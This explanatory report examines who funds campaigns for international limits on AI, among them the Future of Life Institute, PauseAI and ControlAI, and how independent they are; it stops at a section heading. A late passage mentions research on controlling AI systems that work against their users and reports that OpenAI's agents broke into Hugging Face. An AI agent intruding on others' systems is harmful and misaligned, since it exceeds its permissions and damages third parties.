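# Who funds international campaigns for limits on AI, and how independent they are seen to be

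## What backing a campaign involves, and what independence means

A limit campaign is an organised effort to get governments to ban or restrict some development or use of artificial intelligence, usually by international agreement. The oldest large campaign concerns weapons, while the newer ones mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. Their demand reached the US Senate in September 2026, when Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, the first such call by a prominent American politician according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

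Most of the people who sign a campaign's statements do not fund it, and opponents have used this to argue against such campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist turned adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaire donors. Whether a charge like that holds depends on who paid for what, and on what the payment allowed the funders to decide.

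### The main campaigns

Stop Killer Robots, formed in 2012, is a coalition of more than 270 nongovernmental organisations working in over 70 countries. It wants a treaty that bans both autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and all systems that use sensors to target people, and that regulates the rest, according to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 with staff in the US and Europe, is best known for its open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause.

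In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed with a shorter, stricter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". FLI's website lists 134,015 signatures for the statement.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are specific AI behaviours or uses that would be forbidden everywhere. Its organisers give examples, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human permission, but they do not endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

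PauseAI began in 2023 as a group of volunteers. It holds protests, gets citizens to write to their representatives, and demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its leaders da Rui and Fournes describe groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, which outsiders often miss and which matters when tracing their funding.

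ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, wants an international prohibition on superintelligence and pursues it mainly by briefing lawmakers and paying for publicity. Its *2025 Impact report* claims briefings with over 200 parliamentarians and the support of more than 110 lawmakers in the UK.

Arguments about who funds these groups often involve effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement's ideas to utilitarian moral philosophy, evidence-based charity and an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. Its adherents habitually ask what a gift would change. If ten other teams are already pursuing Alice's line of research, paying Alice achieves little, because somebody else would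 probably have found her results. By this reasoning, an enormous danger that few people work on is a good cause to fund, and some EA donors have put AI risk first (others give to global health or animal welfare). But a donor who belongs to EA does not necessarily support a ban. Campos and Schiff describe a persistent split among funders and researchers between those who favour working with AI companies on safety and those who want development stopped until someone has solved the technical problem.

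### Forms of backing

Backing a campaign here means giving it money, staff, legal hosting, secretariat work or paid publicity. Some of these forms leave the backer with much more control than others.

| Form | What the backer provides | What the backer can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted gift | Money for any use | Whether to give again |
| Endowment | A fund that the organisation owns and spends from over years | Very little, unless the donor attached terms or holds a board seat |
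| Project grant | Money for a named task | The task, and usually whether the results satisfy |
| Regranting | Money that travels through another organisation | The first donor picks the intermediary; the intermediary picks the recipient and the terms |
| Legal hosting | A registered body that holds the campaign's money and signs its contracts | Spending and hiring, and whether to go on hosting |
| Staff and secretariat | People who draft texts, invite supporters and answer the press | Daily wording, timing and the guest list |
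| Paid advertising | Bought space, or fees to people with an audience | The message, the audience and the moment |

An organisation can spend an unrestricted gift as it chooses, but the donor decides whether to give again, and that matters a great deal to a small organisation. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000 and wrote in mid-2026 that their funds would run out in October. They said PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive. A donor who could give that much would hardly need a contract clause to be listened to. An organisation with an endowment, such as FLI, faces much less of this pressure.

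How much a project grant affects a group's independence depends largely on the project. A grant for an opinion survey leaves the group's positions alone, but a grant for messaging may influence them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who has spent years mapping the links among AI-risk groups, points to $500,000 that FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with the social effects of technology, for policy work and "messaging cohesion". That wording comes close to describing payment for agreement, but the Center may already have agreed with FLI and taken the grant without changing its message. We can't tell which from the stated purpose alone.

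Regranting shifts control from the original donor to the organisation that passes the money on. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and *One year of PauseAI UK* names PauseAI's global organisation as the source of its funding up to the end of June 2026. Someone who gave to the global body therefore helped to pay British staff without dealing with them. National groups use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global body can revoke, and they may add to the shared public positions but not contradict them. Da Rui and Fournes defend this arrangement as a way to grow fast without the movement's values drifting. It also gives the global body more say over the British group's message than the original donor has.

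Legal hosting is easy to overlook because the host may never comment on policy. A campaign that is not a legal entity cannot open a bank account or employ anyone, so a host that does these things for it can halt it. PauseAI has been a registered foundation only since February 2024, according to its donation page.

Campaigns often pay others to publicise their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The other side pays for publicity too. Obsolete, quoting WIRED, describes marketing agencies that offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the message that China's rise in AI is a threat. Their client, Build American AI, a group allied with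 an industry-funded political committee, chose that theme before any presenter agreed to take part. Presenters can refuse or insist on writing the script, but viewers seldom learn how much of it the sponsor saw.

Larger budgets would pay for more advertising and more briefings of lawmakers. FLI announced a multimillion-dollar advocacy campaign in the United States in February 2026. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that such a budget would let ControlAI buy on the order of two billion ad impressions and employ about 18 full-time staff to brief the US Congress.

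### Signing, organising and paying

People who sign a campaign's statement are not necessarily members of the campaign, though critics and supporters both tend to treat them that way. For example, more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed the Global Call, but the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised it, alongside 20 partner organisations, according to its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). CeSIA and The Future Society now manage the campaign, including handling the press and reviewing each signature before publication. The answers on the campaign's website carry a note that they may not reflect every signatory's views.

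PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety (an American nonprofit), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai all signed the Global Call, but they do not run it. Signing commits them to a few sentences. They have no say in the campaign's press releases and no obligation to whoever pays the organisers' salaries.

FLI was much more involved in the Statement on Superintelligence. It organised the text, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted at the launch, and it runs the address for corrections and press enquiries. It also timed a national poll to appear with the statement. FLI's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), highlighted the poll's finding that 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists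 agree that it is safe and controllable. Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed the statement, but signing did not commit them to FLI's other positions. About 5,000 of the signatures came through a parallel petition by Ekō, another campaigning group.

The Future of Life Institute checks the names on its letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. These checks are useful evidence that the signers exist. They don't show who paid for the website or the launch, and someone could have paid for both without signing anything.

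Shared signatures are poor evidence of shared funding. FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI and Ekō all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but so did two labor unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

### Actual and perceived independence

A campaign is actually independent if its positions would be the same whatever its donor's wishes or interests were. Perceived independence is how independent outsiders believe the campaign to be. Sacks's accusation, true or false, lowers perceived independence among people who trust him. If a donor quietly rewrites a campaign's demands, the campaign loses its actual independence, but outsiders may still think it is as independent as before.

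Actual independence is hard to establish because it depends on what the campaign would have said under another donor, which no one can observe. Agreement between a campaign and its donor is weak evidence of influence, since donors pick groups they already agree with. The absence of instructions is also weak evidence of independence, since staff who know what pleases the donor can trim their demands without being asked. It is more practical to ask three narrower questions that contracts, shareholdings or accounts can help answer.

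- Can the donor direct the positions?
- Does the donor gain or lose by the outcome?
- Could the campaign survive if the donor left?

Direction means formal power over a campaign, such as a right to approve texts, a seat on the board, or a licence that the donor can withdraw. PauseAI's global body has such power over PauseAI UK, though it may not use it. Few people would find such power improper within a federation.

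A donor's gain or loss from a campaign matters here only if it creates a conflict of interest, meaning a private stake that could bias the donor's judgment, whether or not it does. Shares in an AI company are the obvious example. Miotti and colleagues argue that almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence, so nearly everyone benefits if a ban prevents it. If they are right about the danger, a donor who shares in that benefit has the same interest as everybody else. Campos and Schiff see another source of bias in friendships and professional ties between AI-safety funders and AI companies, which may make the funders reluctant to support anything too hostile to the industry. That would bias a campaign towards asking for less, the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

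Some campaign groups have already run short of money. In 2024 PauseAI US received nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had already given it several smaller, faster grants. Its leadership had not expected the refusal, and PauseAI US (2024) appealed to the public for donations because it had money only until the end of that year. The organisation survived and still existed in mid-2026, when da Rui and Fournes were careful to distinguish their own organisation from it. By then PauseAI UK was making a similar appeal, with enough money left for about three months of minimal spending. PauseAI France was better placed, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. Campos and Schiff use the disgrace of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried to show how exposed a movement is when it relies on a few rich donors, and they suggest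 a broader base of donors as the remedy.

Two invented cases show that the answers need not go together. In the first, an AI company called Alder secretly pays nearly the whole budget of a campaign to ban a kind of system that only Alder's rival sells. Everything the campaign says is true. Its staff write every word themselves without knowing where the money comes from, and Alder cannot direct the campaign's positions. But Alder would gain a lot if the ban passed, and the campaign would close within months if Alder stopped funding it.

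This campaign has actual independence by the strict definition, because its staff would write the same things whatever Alder wanted. Many people will reasonably find that hard to accept, since Alder chose which true things the public would hear and paid for none about its own products. Alder's secrecy also keeps the campaign's perceived independence falsely high, which brings the arrangement close to a front group, an organisation that hides who created or controls it. If the payments became public, trust in the campaign would probably collapse, even though its claims would be as true as before.

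Suppose a retired teacher, Berg, founded a campaign and still gives it a modest sum, while thousands of small donors cover the other costs. She owns no shares and has no career to advance, so she has no private stake in the outcome. She openly writes the campaign's text herself, and its statutes give her the final word on it, so she can direct its positions completely. The campaign would carry on with someone else's draft if she left, but it is not actually independent of her, because its text would have been different if she had held other opinions. Outsiders might still trust it because they see that she has nothing to gain.

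Alder and Berg get opposite answers to all three questions. A critic who discovers that Alder has an interest in the ban has found a conflict of interest, but must still show that it changed what the campaign said. Discovering that Berg wrote the text shows that she had control, but the critic must still find a motive for misusing that control. To fix these problems, Alder's campaign needs to disclose its donor and find other money, while Berg's needs a rule that lets somebody overrule her.

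## The Future of Life Institute and its endowment

PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not face that problem for now, because it is funded almost entirely by a single gift of cryptocurrency from 2021. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) calls part of that gift an endowment and says it helps to guarantee the organisation's independence. In March 2026 the donor, Vitalik Buterin, publicly criticised FLI's direction since the gift. Together, his criticism and FLI's accounts provide a fair test of how far an endowment makes a campaign independent of its donor.

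### Musk's grant and Buterin's tokens

FLI's first large donor was Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). The money was for research rather than campaigning, and the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes it as seed funding for the first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI now refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's.

The $10 million can't all have reached FLI in 2015. FLI's American tax filings, reproduced on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, show total contributions of only $2.1 million for that year, and the running total since FLI's founding did not pass $10 million until 2018. Musk may have paid in instalments, or some of the money may have gone to researchers by another route. FLI remained small, taking in about $13.5 million between 2014 and 2020 and reporting no salaries in those years. At least $626,000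 of the total came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, whose *Future of Life Institute* page lists four general-support grants between 2017 and 2020. At the end of 2020 FLI owned $2.4 million.

Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies. In 2021 he gave FLI a large amount of shiba inu, a "meme coin", which is a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and whose price depends mostly on enthusiasm. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile values the gift at $665.8 million. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, reported that FLI raised roughly $500 million from it. The figures differ because the first is the tokens' value on paper and the second is what FLI received by selling them.

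Under American accounting rules, a charity records a gift at its market value when it arrives. For a meme coin, that value comes from the latest trades, which are usually small. Selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth pushes the price down, and the price may also fall for other reasons before the selling is finished. FLI's tax filing for 2021 lists $670.5 million in contributions and a loss of $123.6 million on assets sold. FLI had owned almost nothing before the gift, so most of that loss presumably came from the tokens. Subtracting the loss from the $665.8 million gift leaves about $542 million.

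FLI then lost another $90.0 million on sales in 2022. Some or all of that loss may have come from ordinary investments, since shares and cryptocurrencies both fell that year. If it all came from leftover tokens, the gift raised about $452 million, so "roughly $500 million" is a reasonable round number. The $1 billion in Malwa's headline is higher than any figure in FLI's filings. About $500 million is the better figure for adding up the money behind limit campaigns, because FLI never had the rest to spend.

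### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, the fall came from $372.7 million in grants that FLI made during 2022 and $150.8 million in investment losses. The annual report for that year does not show this. It gives total 2022 expenditure as $4.4 million, under the heading "Expenditures for FLI activities", and excludes the grants.

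About half of the $372.7 million went to establish two FLI affiliates. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page, part of a database built from tax filings, lists $162.6 million for the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. The page does not identify the recipients of most of the other half, so other bodies may also hold large sums that came from Buterin's tokens.

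Lightcone is a Nevada charity with no employees. It holds investments and makes grants, formally in support of the Future of Life Foundation's mission, which is much the same as FLI's: to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. A copy of its first tax filing on Siviq, a site that republishes such documents, lists assets of $147.7 million at the end of 2022. Most of this was in publicly traded securities, with $6.5 million in hedge funds and $11.6 million in unnamed private companies. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page lists a later figure of $174.4 million, apparently total assets at the end of 2024.

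Lightcone, an affiliate of FLI, now provides nearly all of FLI's income. FLI's finances page says that FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the difference between income and expenditure from "funds functioning as an endowment". The audited Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, however, report an income of $45.4 million, nearly as much as FLI spent, and total assets of only $5.7 million. The accounts differ because FLI describes the money from Lightcone as endowment funds, while the auditors treat the two organisations as separate and count the $45,197,838 that Lightcone gave FLI that year as a contribution. Lightcone is the single donor that, according to the auditors' notes, supplied 99% of FLI's revenue.

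The table combines these statements with the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024. The 2022 marketing figure is an estimate based on the percentages in that year's annual report.

| Year | Total spending | Grants made | Marketing and media | Received from Lightcone | All other donations | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $379.0m | $372.7m | about $0.7m | none | $21,898 | $11.6m |
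| 2023 | $16.3m | $9.2m | $1.0m | $4.25m | $624,714 | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $17.4m | $7.3m | $1.9m | $21.05m | $86,620 | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $46.2m | $26.7m | $5.8m | $45.2m | $36,821 | $4.3m |

Other donations are very small. FLI says on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014, but in 2025 donors other than Lightcone gave less than 0.1% of its revenue. The highest total in recent years was in 2023, when, according to InfluenceWatch, one person gave $600,000 of the $624,714 donated.

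The Future of Life Institute's directors can spend its endowment, and they have been doing so faster each year. In the strict sense, an endowment is money that the donor has required the recipient to keep. Buterin's gift was unconditional, and the auditors found no donor restrictions on any of FLI's remaining assets. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page used the phrase "our endowment". The current version uses "funds functioning as an endowment", the accountants' term for money that a board has decided to invest for the long run but can decide to spend.

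Some of FLI's money pays for things that have little to do with limits on AI. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on the boards of seven related nonprofits: Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, the Windfall Trust and Wise Ancestors. FLI put $1.1 million into launching Wise Ancestors, which sequences and stores the DNA of wild species to help conserve them. Lightcone has given about $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which FLI also funded to build "truth-finding tools", and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation, another related body. FLI pays some salaries and other costs for its affiliates and claims the money back. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed it $959,308 for such costs.

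### What FLI spends on limit campaigns

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million (58%) on grants, $5.8 million (13%) on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on staff. Grants nearly quadrupled from 2024. Media spending was three times the 2024 figure and six times the 2023 figure. The audited statements give only a total for grants and don't name recipients, so the accounts alone don't show which campaigns, if any, received this money.

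FLI doesn't report what each of its open letters cost either, but its accounts give upper limits for publicity. It spent $961,000 on marketing and communications in 2023, the year of the pause letter, so publicity for its best-known intervention cost less than that, excluding staff time. The equivalent limit for the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, is $5.8 million. The latest accounts end before the multimillion-dollar American advocacy campaign that FLI announced in February 2026 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of the following month.

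On autonomous weapons, FLI mostly contributes expertise. According to its *2023 Annual Report*, FLI staff advised the Costa Rican government that year on a regional conference, which ended with Latin American countries jointly supporting a treaty. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes similar work at a West African conference in Sierra Leone and at a meeting in Vienna that drew representatives of 144 states. FLI also wrote a guide to autonomous weapons for diplomats. A tally of grants to campaign groups would miss this work, though it may have brought a treaty closer than many of the grants did.

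Grants to other advocacy groups are easier to list. Besides the $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, FLI's annual reports include these:

| Recipient | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Future Society | $365,000 | 2023 | General support |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $481,000 | 2023 | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | 2023 | General support |
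| Encode | $250,000 | 2024 | General support |
| The Elders | $294,160 | 2024 | Project on "long-view leadership" |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,850,000 | 2024 | General support |

FLI funded two of the three organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, before the campaign existed. This links FLI to the campaign but doesn't show that FLI paid for it. The Future Society's grant came two years before the launch and could be spent on anything, and the Berkeley centre's money was for a research collaboration.

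Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation, worked with FLI and ControlAI on the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in 2024. FLI gave Encode $250,000 that year. The two would be counted as separate members of the coalition even though FLI was helping to fund Encode, which may well have joined without the money.

Several of FLI's largest published grants paid for research rather than campaigning. In 2023 it listed $1.86 million for FAR AI, which does technical safety research, and $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear, biological and other risks.

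These grants are hard to check against FLI's tax filings. The 2023 annual report lists at least $8.6 million in grants to outside groups. The *Future of Life Institute* page on Grantable, another database of filings, counts only four grants from FLI itself that year. Judging by the amounts in Kindora's list, they were $6.5 million to Lightcone, $2.1 million to Improve the News and two small grants. One of the small grants was $35,000 to The Future Society, about a tenth of the figure in the annual report.

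The most likely explanation is a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. A donor pays money in and later recommends who should receive it, but the charity legally owns the money and makes the payments. FLI gave $10 million to one such charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, in 2021, and Lightcone put another $10 million into a fund there in 2022. FLI's annual report lists its 2023 grants as amounts "recommended", the term such funds use. The arrangement is legal and common, and FLI lists the grants on its website. But FLI's tax filings alone would show only the payments into the fund, not which campaigns received the money.

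### Buterin's objections

By early 2026, people online were regularly citing Buterin's gift to connect him with FLI's policy work. He responded on X on 13 March. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes the opening of his post, in which he proposes to explain "the nature of my connection to them" and where he and FLI agree and differ. He said he had given a large sum but took no part in running FLI and did not endorse everything it did.

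Buterin also gave more than he intended. According to Malwa, he expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for the tokens, but the sale brought in 20 to 50 times that. The size of the gift is therefore weak evidence of his commitment to FLI's politics. His low estimate may also help explain why he attached no conditions, since he had less reason to negotiate terms for a gift of joke currency that he expected to bring in at most $25 million than for one he knew would bring in half a billion.

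Buterin mainly objected to FLI's methods. When he made the gift, FLI had a broad plan for reducing several kinds of risk to humanity's survival. He wrote that it had since gone through "an internal pivot" towards cultural and political action, and he worried that such large-scale political campaigning could lead to "authoritarian" outcomes.

His example, as reported by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, was biological safety. Buterin feared that restrictions meant to stop AI from helping people make pathogens could end in a ban on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. A law might, for instance, require every AI model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but users can remove the refusals from a downloadable model, so a government that is serious about enforcement might decide that only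 a complete ban on such models would work. Advanced AI would then belong to a few companies and the states that license them, and Buterin thinks this concentration of power is itself dangerous.

He favours what he calls d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, over controls. D/acc means building technologies that protect people and making them open to everyone. His examples include secure computer hardware and early detection of pandemics. On this view, a society with good defences can live with many people having powerful AI, so nobody needs the authority to decide who may have it.

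To justify its political work, FLI argues in its 2024 annual report that commercial pressure pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety and that promises don't hold them back. When 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments before a summit in Seoul that year, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". If FLI is right, better pandemic detection would be welcome but would not slow a company about to build a system it could not control. Buterin's approach works only if defences can keep up with AI, while FLI's requires trusting governments with a power they might abuse. Neither side has much evidence yet, because nobody has tried a ban on this scale and no defence has faced a superintelligent system.

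Whether FLI pivoted is debatable. It dates its AI policy work to 2017, four years before Buterin's gift, so it was already lobbying when he gave. But he is right about the scale of the change. In 2022 FLI put about 15% of its $4.4 million operating budget, or roughly $660,000, into advocacy in the EU and the US. By 2024 it was reporting $5.3 million for policy research, outreach and advocacy. The categories don't match exactly, but no plausible adjustment would account for the difference.

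Buterin criticised FLI but still partly agreed with it, so the break was less complete than press coverage suggested. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* described him as distancing himself from FLI, while MEXC noted that he supported some of its recent moves.

### Whom an endowed campaign answers to

Buterin has no way to act on his objections. He holds no board seat and attached no conditions to his gift, and FLI's directors moved or sold nearly all of it years ago. FLI agrees with him on this point, writing on its finances page that he "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". That version of the page includes the 2025 accounts, so it postdates his statement.

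FLI's largest donor disapproves of the main thing it has done with his money. That FLI did it anyway is better evidence of actual independence than most campaigns can offer. Its endowment allowed it to take that risk. A group in PauseAI's position, with a few months of cash left, would have had to think hard before doing something that its biggest supporter might call authoritarian.

The episode is limited evidence of FLI's independence from Buterin. He stated his objections after FLI turned to politics, and there is no sign that he had pressed it to change course before then, so FLI may never have had to defy him. He also chose FLI because its earlier plans appealed to him. The gift has done less for FLI's perceived independence. Strangers kept attributing its policies to him for years, and FLI itself keeps his name in public view by awarding young AI safety researchers grants called Vitalik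 Buterin Fellowships.

Whoever controls Lightcone could close FLI within weeks by withholding its grant, because FLI's own net assets at the end of 2025 would have covered only about five weeks of spending. In 2022, Lightcone's four directors were Max Tegmark (FLI's president), Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn (a technology investor who has also donated to FLI). All four sit on FLI's five-member board. Unless Lightcone's board has changed a great deal since, FLI depends on a donor run by its own directors.

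So FLI answers mainly to five people, two of whom, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, are related, according to Lightcone's filing. Only one of Lightcone's four directors counted as independent under the tax authority's definition. In 2025 FLI paid one of its directors $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Pay like this is ordinary for senior staff, but it means that a director who wanted to shrink or close FLI would in some cases be voting to end their own job. FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy, and Lightcone reported that it had identified no conflicts in 2022.

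Under American law, a charity must usually show broad public support to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, which is difficult if its money comes from one fortune. "Supporting organisations", which exist to further the work of another charity, are exempt from this requirement. Lightcone has this status as a supporter of the Future of Life Foundation, and FLI's auditors cite the same section of the tax code for FLI. The law therefore accepts a link to one affiliate in place of support from many donors, who might otherwise monitor the group.

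The arrangement resembles Berg's campaign, in which the founder had nothing to gain but could not be overruled. But Berg had thousands of small donors who would notice if she went astray and could stop giving. FLI would have lost only $36,821 in 2025 if every donor outside the group had stopped. Signatories and allied groups have more influence over FLI than these donors do, because an open letter has no effect if nobody signs it. They can refuse to join a particular statement, but they have no vote on what FLI does next.

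None of this suggests that the directors misuse their position. Because they never need to raise money, they can take up unpopular causes early and stick with them, and FLI can easily turn down technology companies' money. Its critics might reasonably prefer that to a campaign that changes its message to suit its current donors. But the endowment FLI cites as a guarantee of its independence makes the board independent not only of donors but also of anyone else who might want to correct it.

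If Lightcone had $174.4 million at the end of 2024 and keeps giving FLI $45 million a year, it will run out of money by about the end of 2028, not counting investment gains or its grants to other groups. FLI would then need new donors or a much smaller budget, unless the 2022 transfers left comparable sums with other affiliates.

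## Grantmakers linked to effective altruism

Unlike FLI, which has an endowment, most organisations that work on AI risk depend on grants, and most of that money comes from a few grantmakers with roots in effective altruism. The main ones are Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Macroscopic Ventures. Together they gave about $520 million to AI safety in 2025. Most of the traceable money paid for research and training. Some went to policy work, and very little seems to have reached campaigns for a pause or a ban.

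The table draws mainly on the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants. Its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The bulletin lists $35 million for SFF in 2025, a total that covers every cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown of the fund's 89 recipients, puts AI's share at 86%, or about $30 million.

| Grantmaker | Whose money | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
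| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | about $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | over $60m | about $350m | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | about $30m | $20m–40m, all causes | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own funds; the bulletin names no donor | about $30m | $100m | 8 |

### How the donors and the companies grew up together

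The history by Campos and Schiff helps explain why the donors favour research and know the AI companies so well. Campos has first-hand knowledge of the field as the founder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that SFF has funded.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 under another name and originally aimed to build human-level AI sooner. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later introduced MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated mission of building advanced AI. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

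In 2015 and 2016 the centre of the field moved away from MIRI. Campos and Schiff associate the change with two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. All three were more optimistic than Yudkowsky. They expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from each system, and they thought the technical problems were solvable. If they were right, it made sense to work inside the companies that had the best models. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Amodei then left to start a competitor, Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

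Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants to the field by 2023. These paid for conferences and the training of young researchers, and helped sustain MIRI. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI, a grant that people in the field still argue about. Critics say it helped OpenAI grow and so sped up what Open Philanthropy was worried about. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere a little later, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in the company's approach to safety. Nobody can check either claim, because both depend on what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

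People's views on what to fund depend partly on how hard they think it is to make AI safe. Someone who thinks researchers can do it, perhaps using AI itself, will want to fund much more research. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is much harder and wants development stopped until a solution is in sight. In his view, the same research grants would do little to make AI safer.

### Coefficient Giving

Nearly all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). It mostly recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays them. Tuna chairs Coefficient's board and Moskovitz holds another of its five seats, so they can change what it does, which Buterin could not do at FLI.

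Coefficient chooses its causes by asking how many people a problem affects, whether other donors neglect it and whether more money would help. Staff then look for grants within each cause, usually through their own research and less often through open applications. The process has become much quicker. The head of AI and biosecurity work writes in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. One or two members of staff can therefore decide whether an applicant receives a very large sum.

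The same post puts spending on technical safety research, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The bulletin's $400 million for 2025 is higher, probably because it counts every public grant from two of Coefficient's funds, including some policy work. The 2026 figure is harder to explain. TNW reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the organization to give away $2 billion in total that year, half of it to global health charities. Spending over $1 billion on AI would leave nothing for biosecurity or farm animals, which Coefficient also funds. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure includes money promised for later years, since several of the big grants run for two or three years.

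Nearly all the grants that Coefficient Giving highlights as examples are for research. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, gets $68 million over three years.

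Berger defended this sort of spending to the news site Semafor, saying that governments move slowly and that with AI companies "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Berger thinks philanthropy can do this kind of work until regulators are ready. His argument supports outside scrutiny of AI companies without requiring a halt to AI development.

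Coefficient's founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, so its grantees are associated with the movement whether or not they share its ideas. Berger defended the movement's goal but conceded that its name has "a lot of baggage at this point."

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

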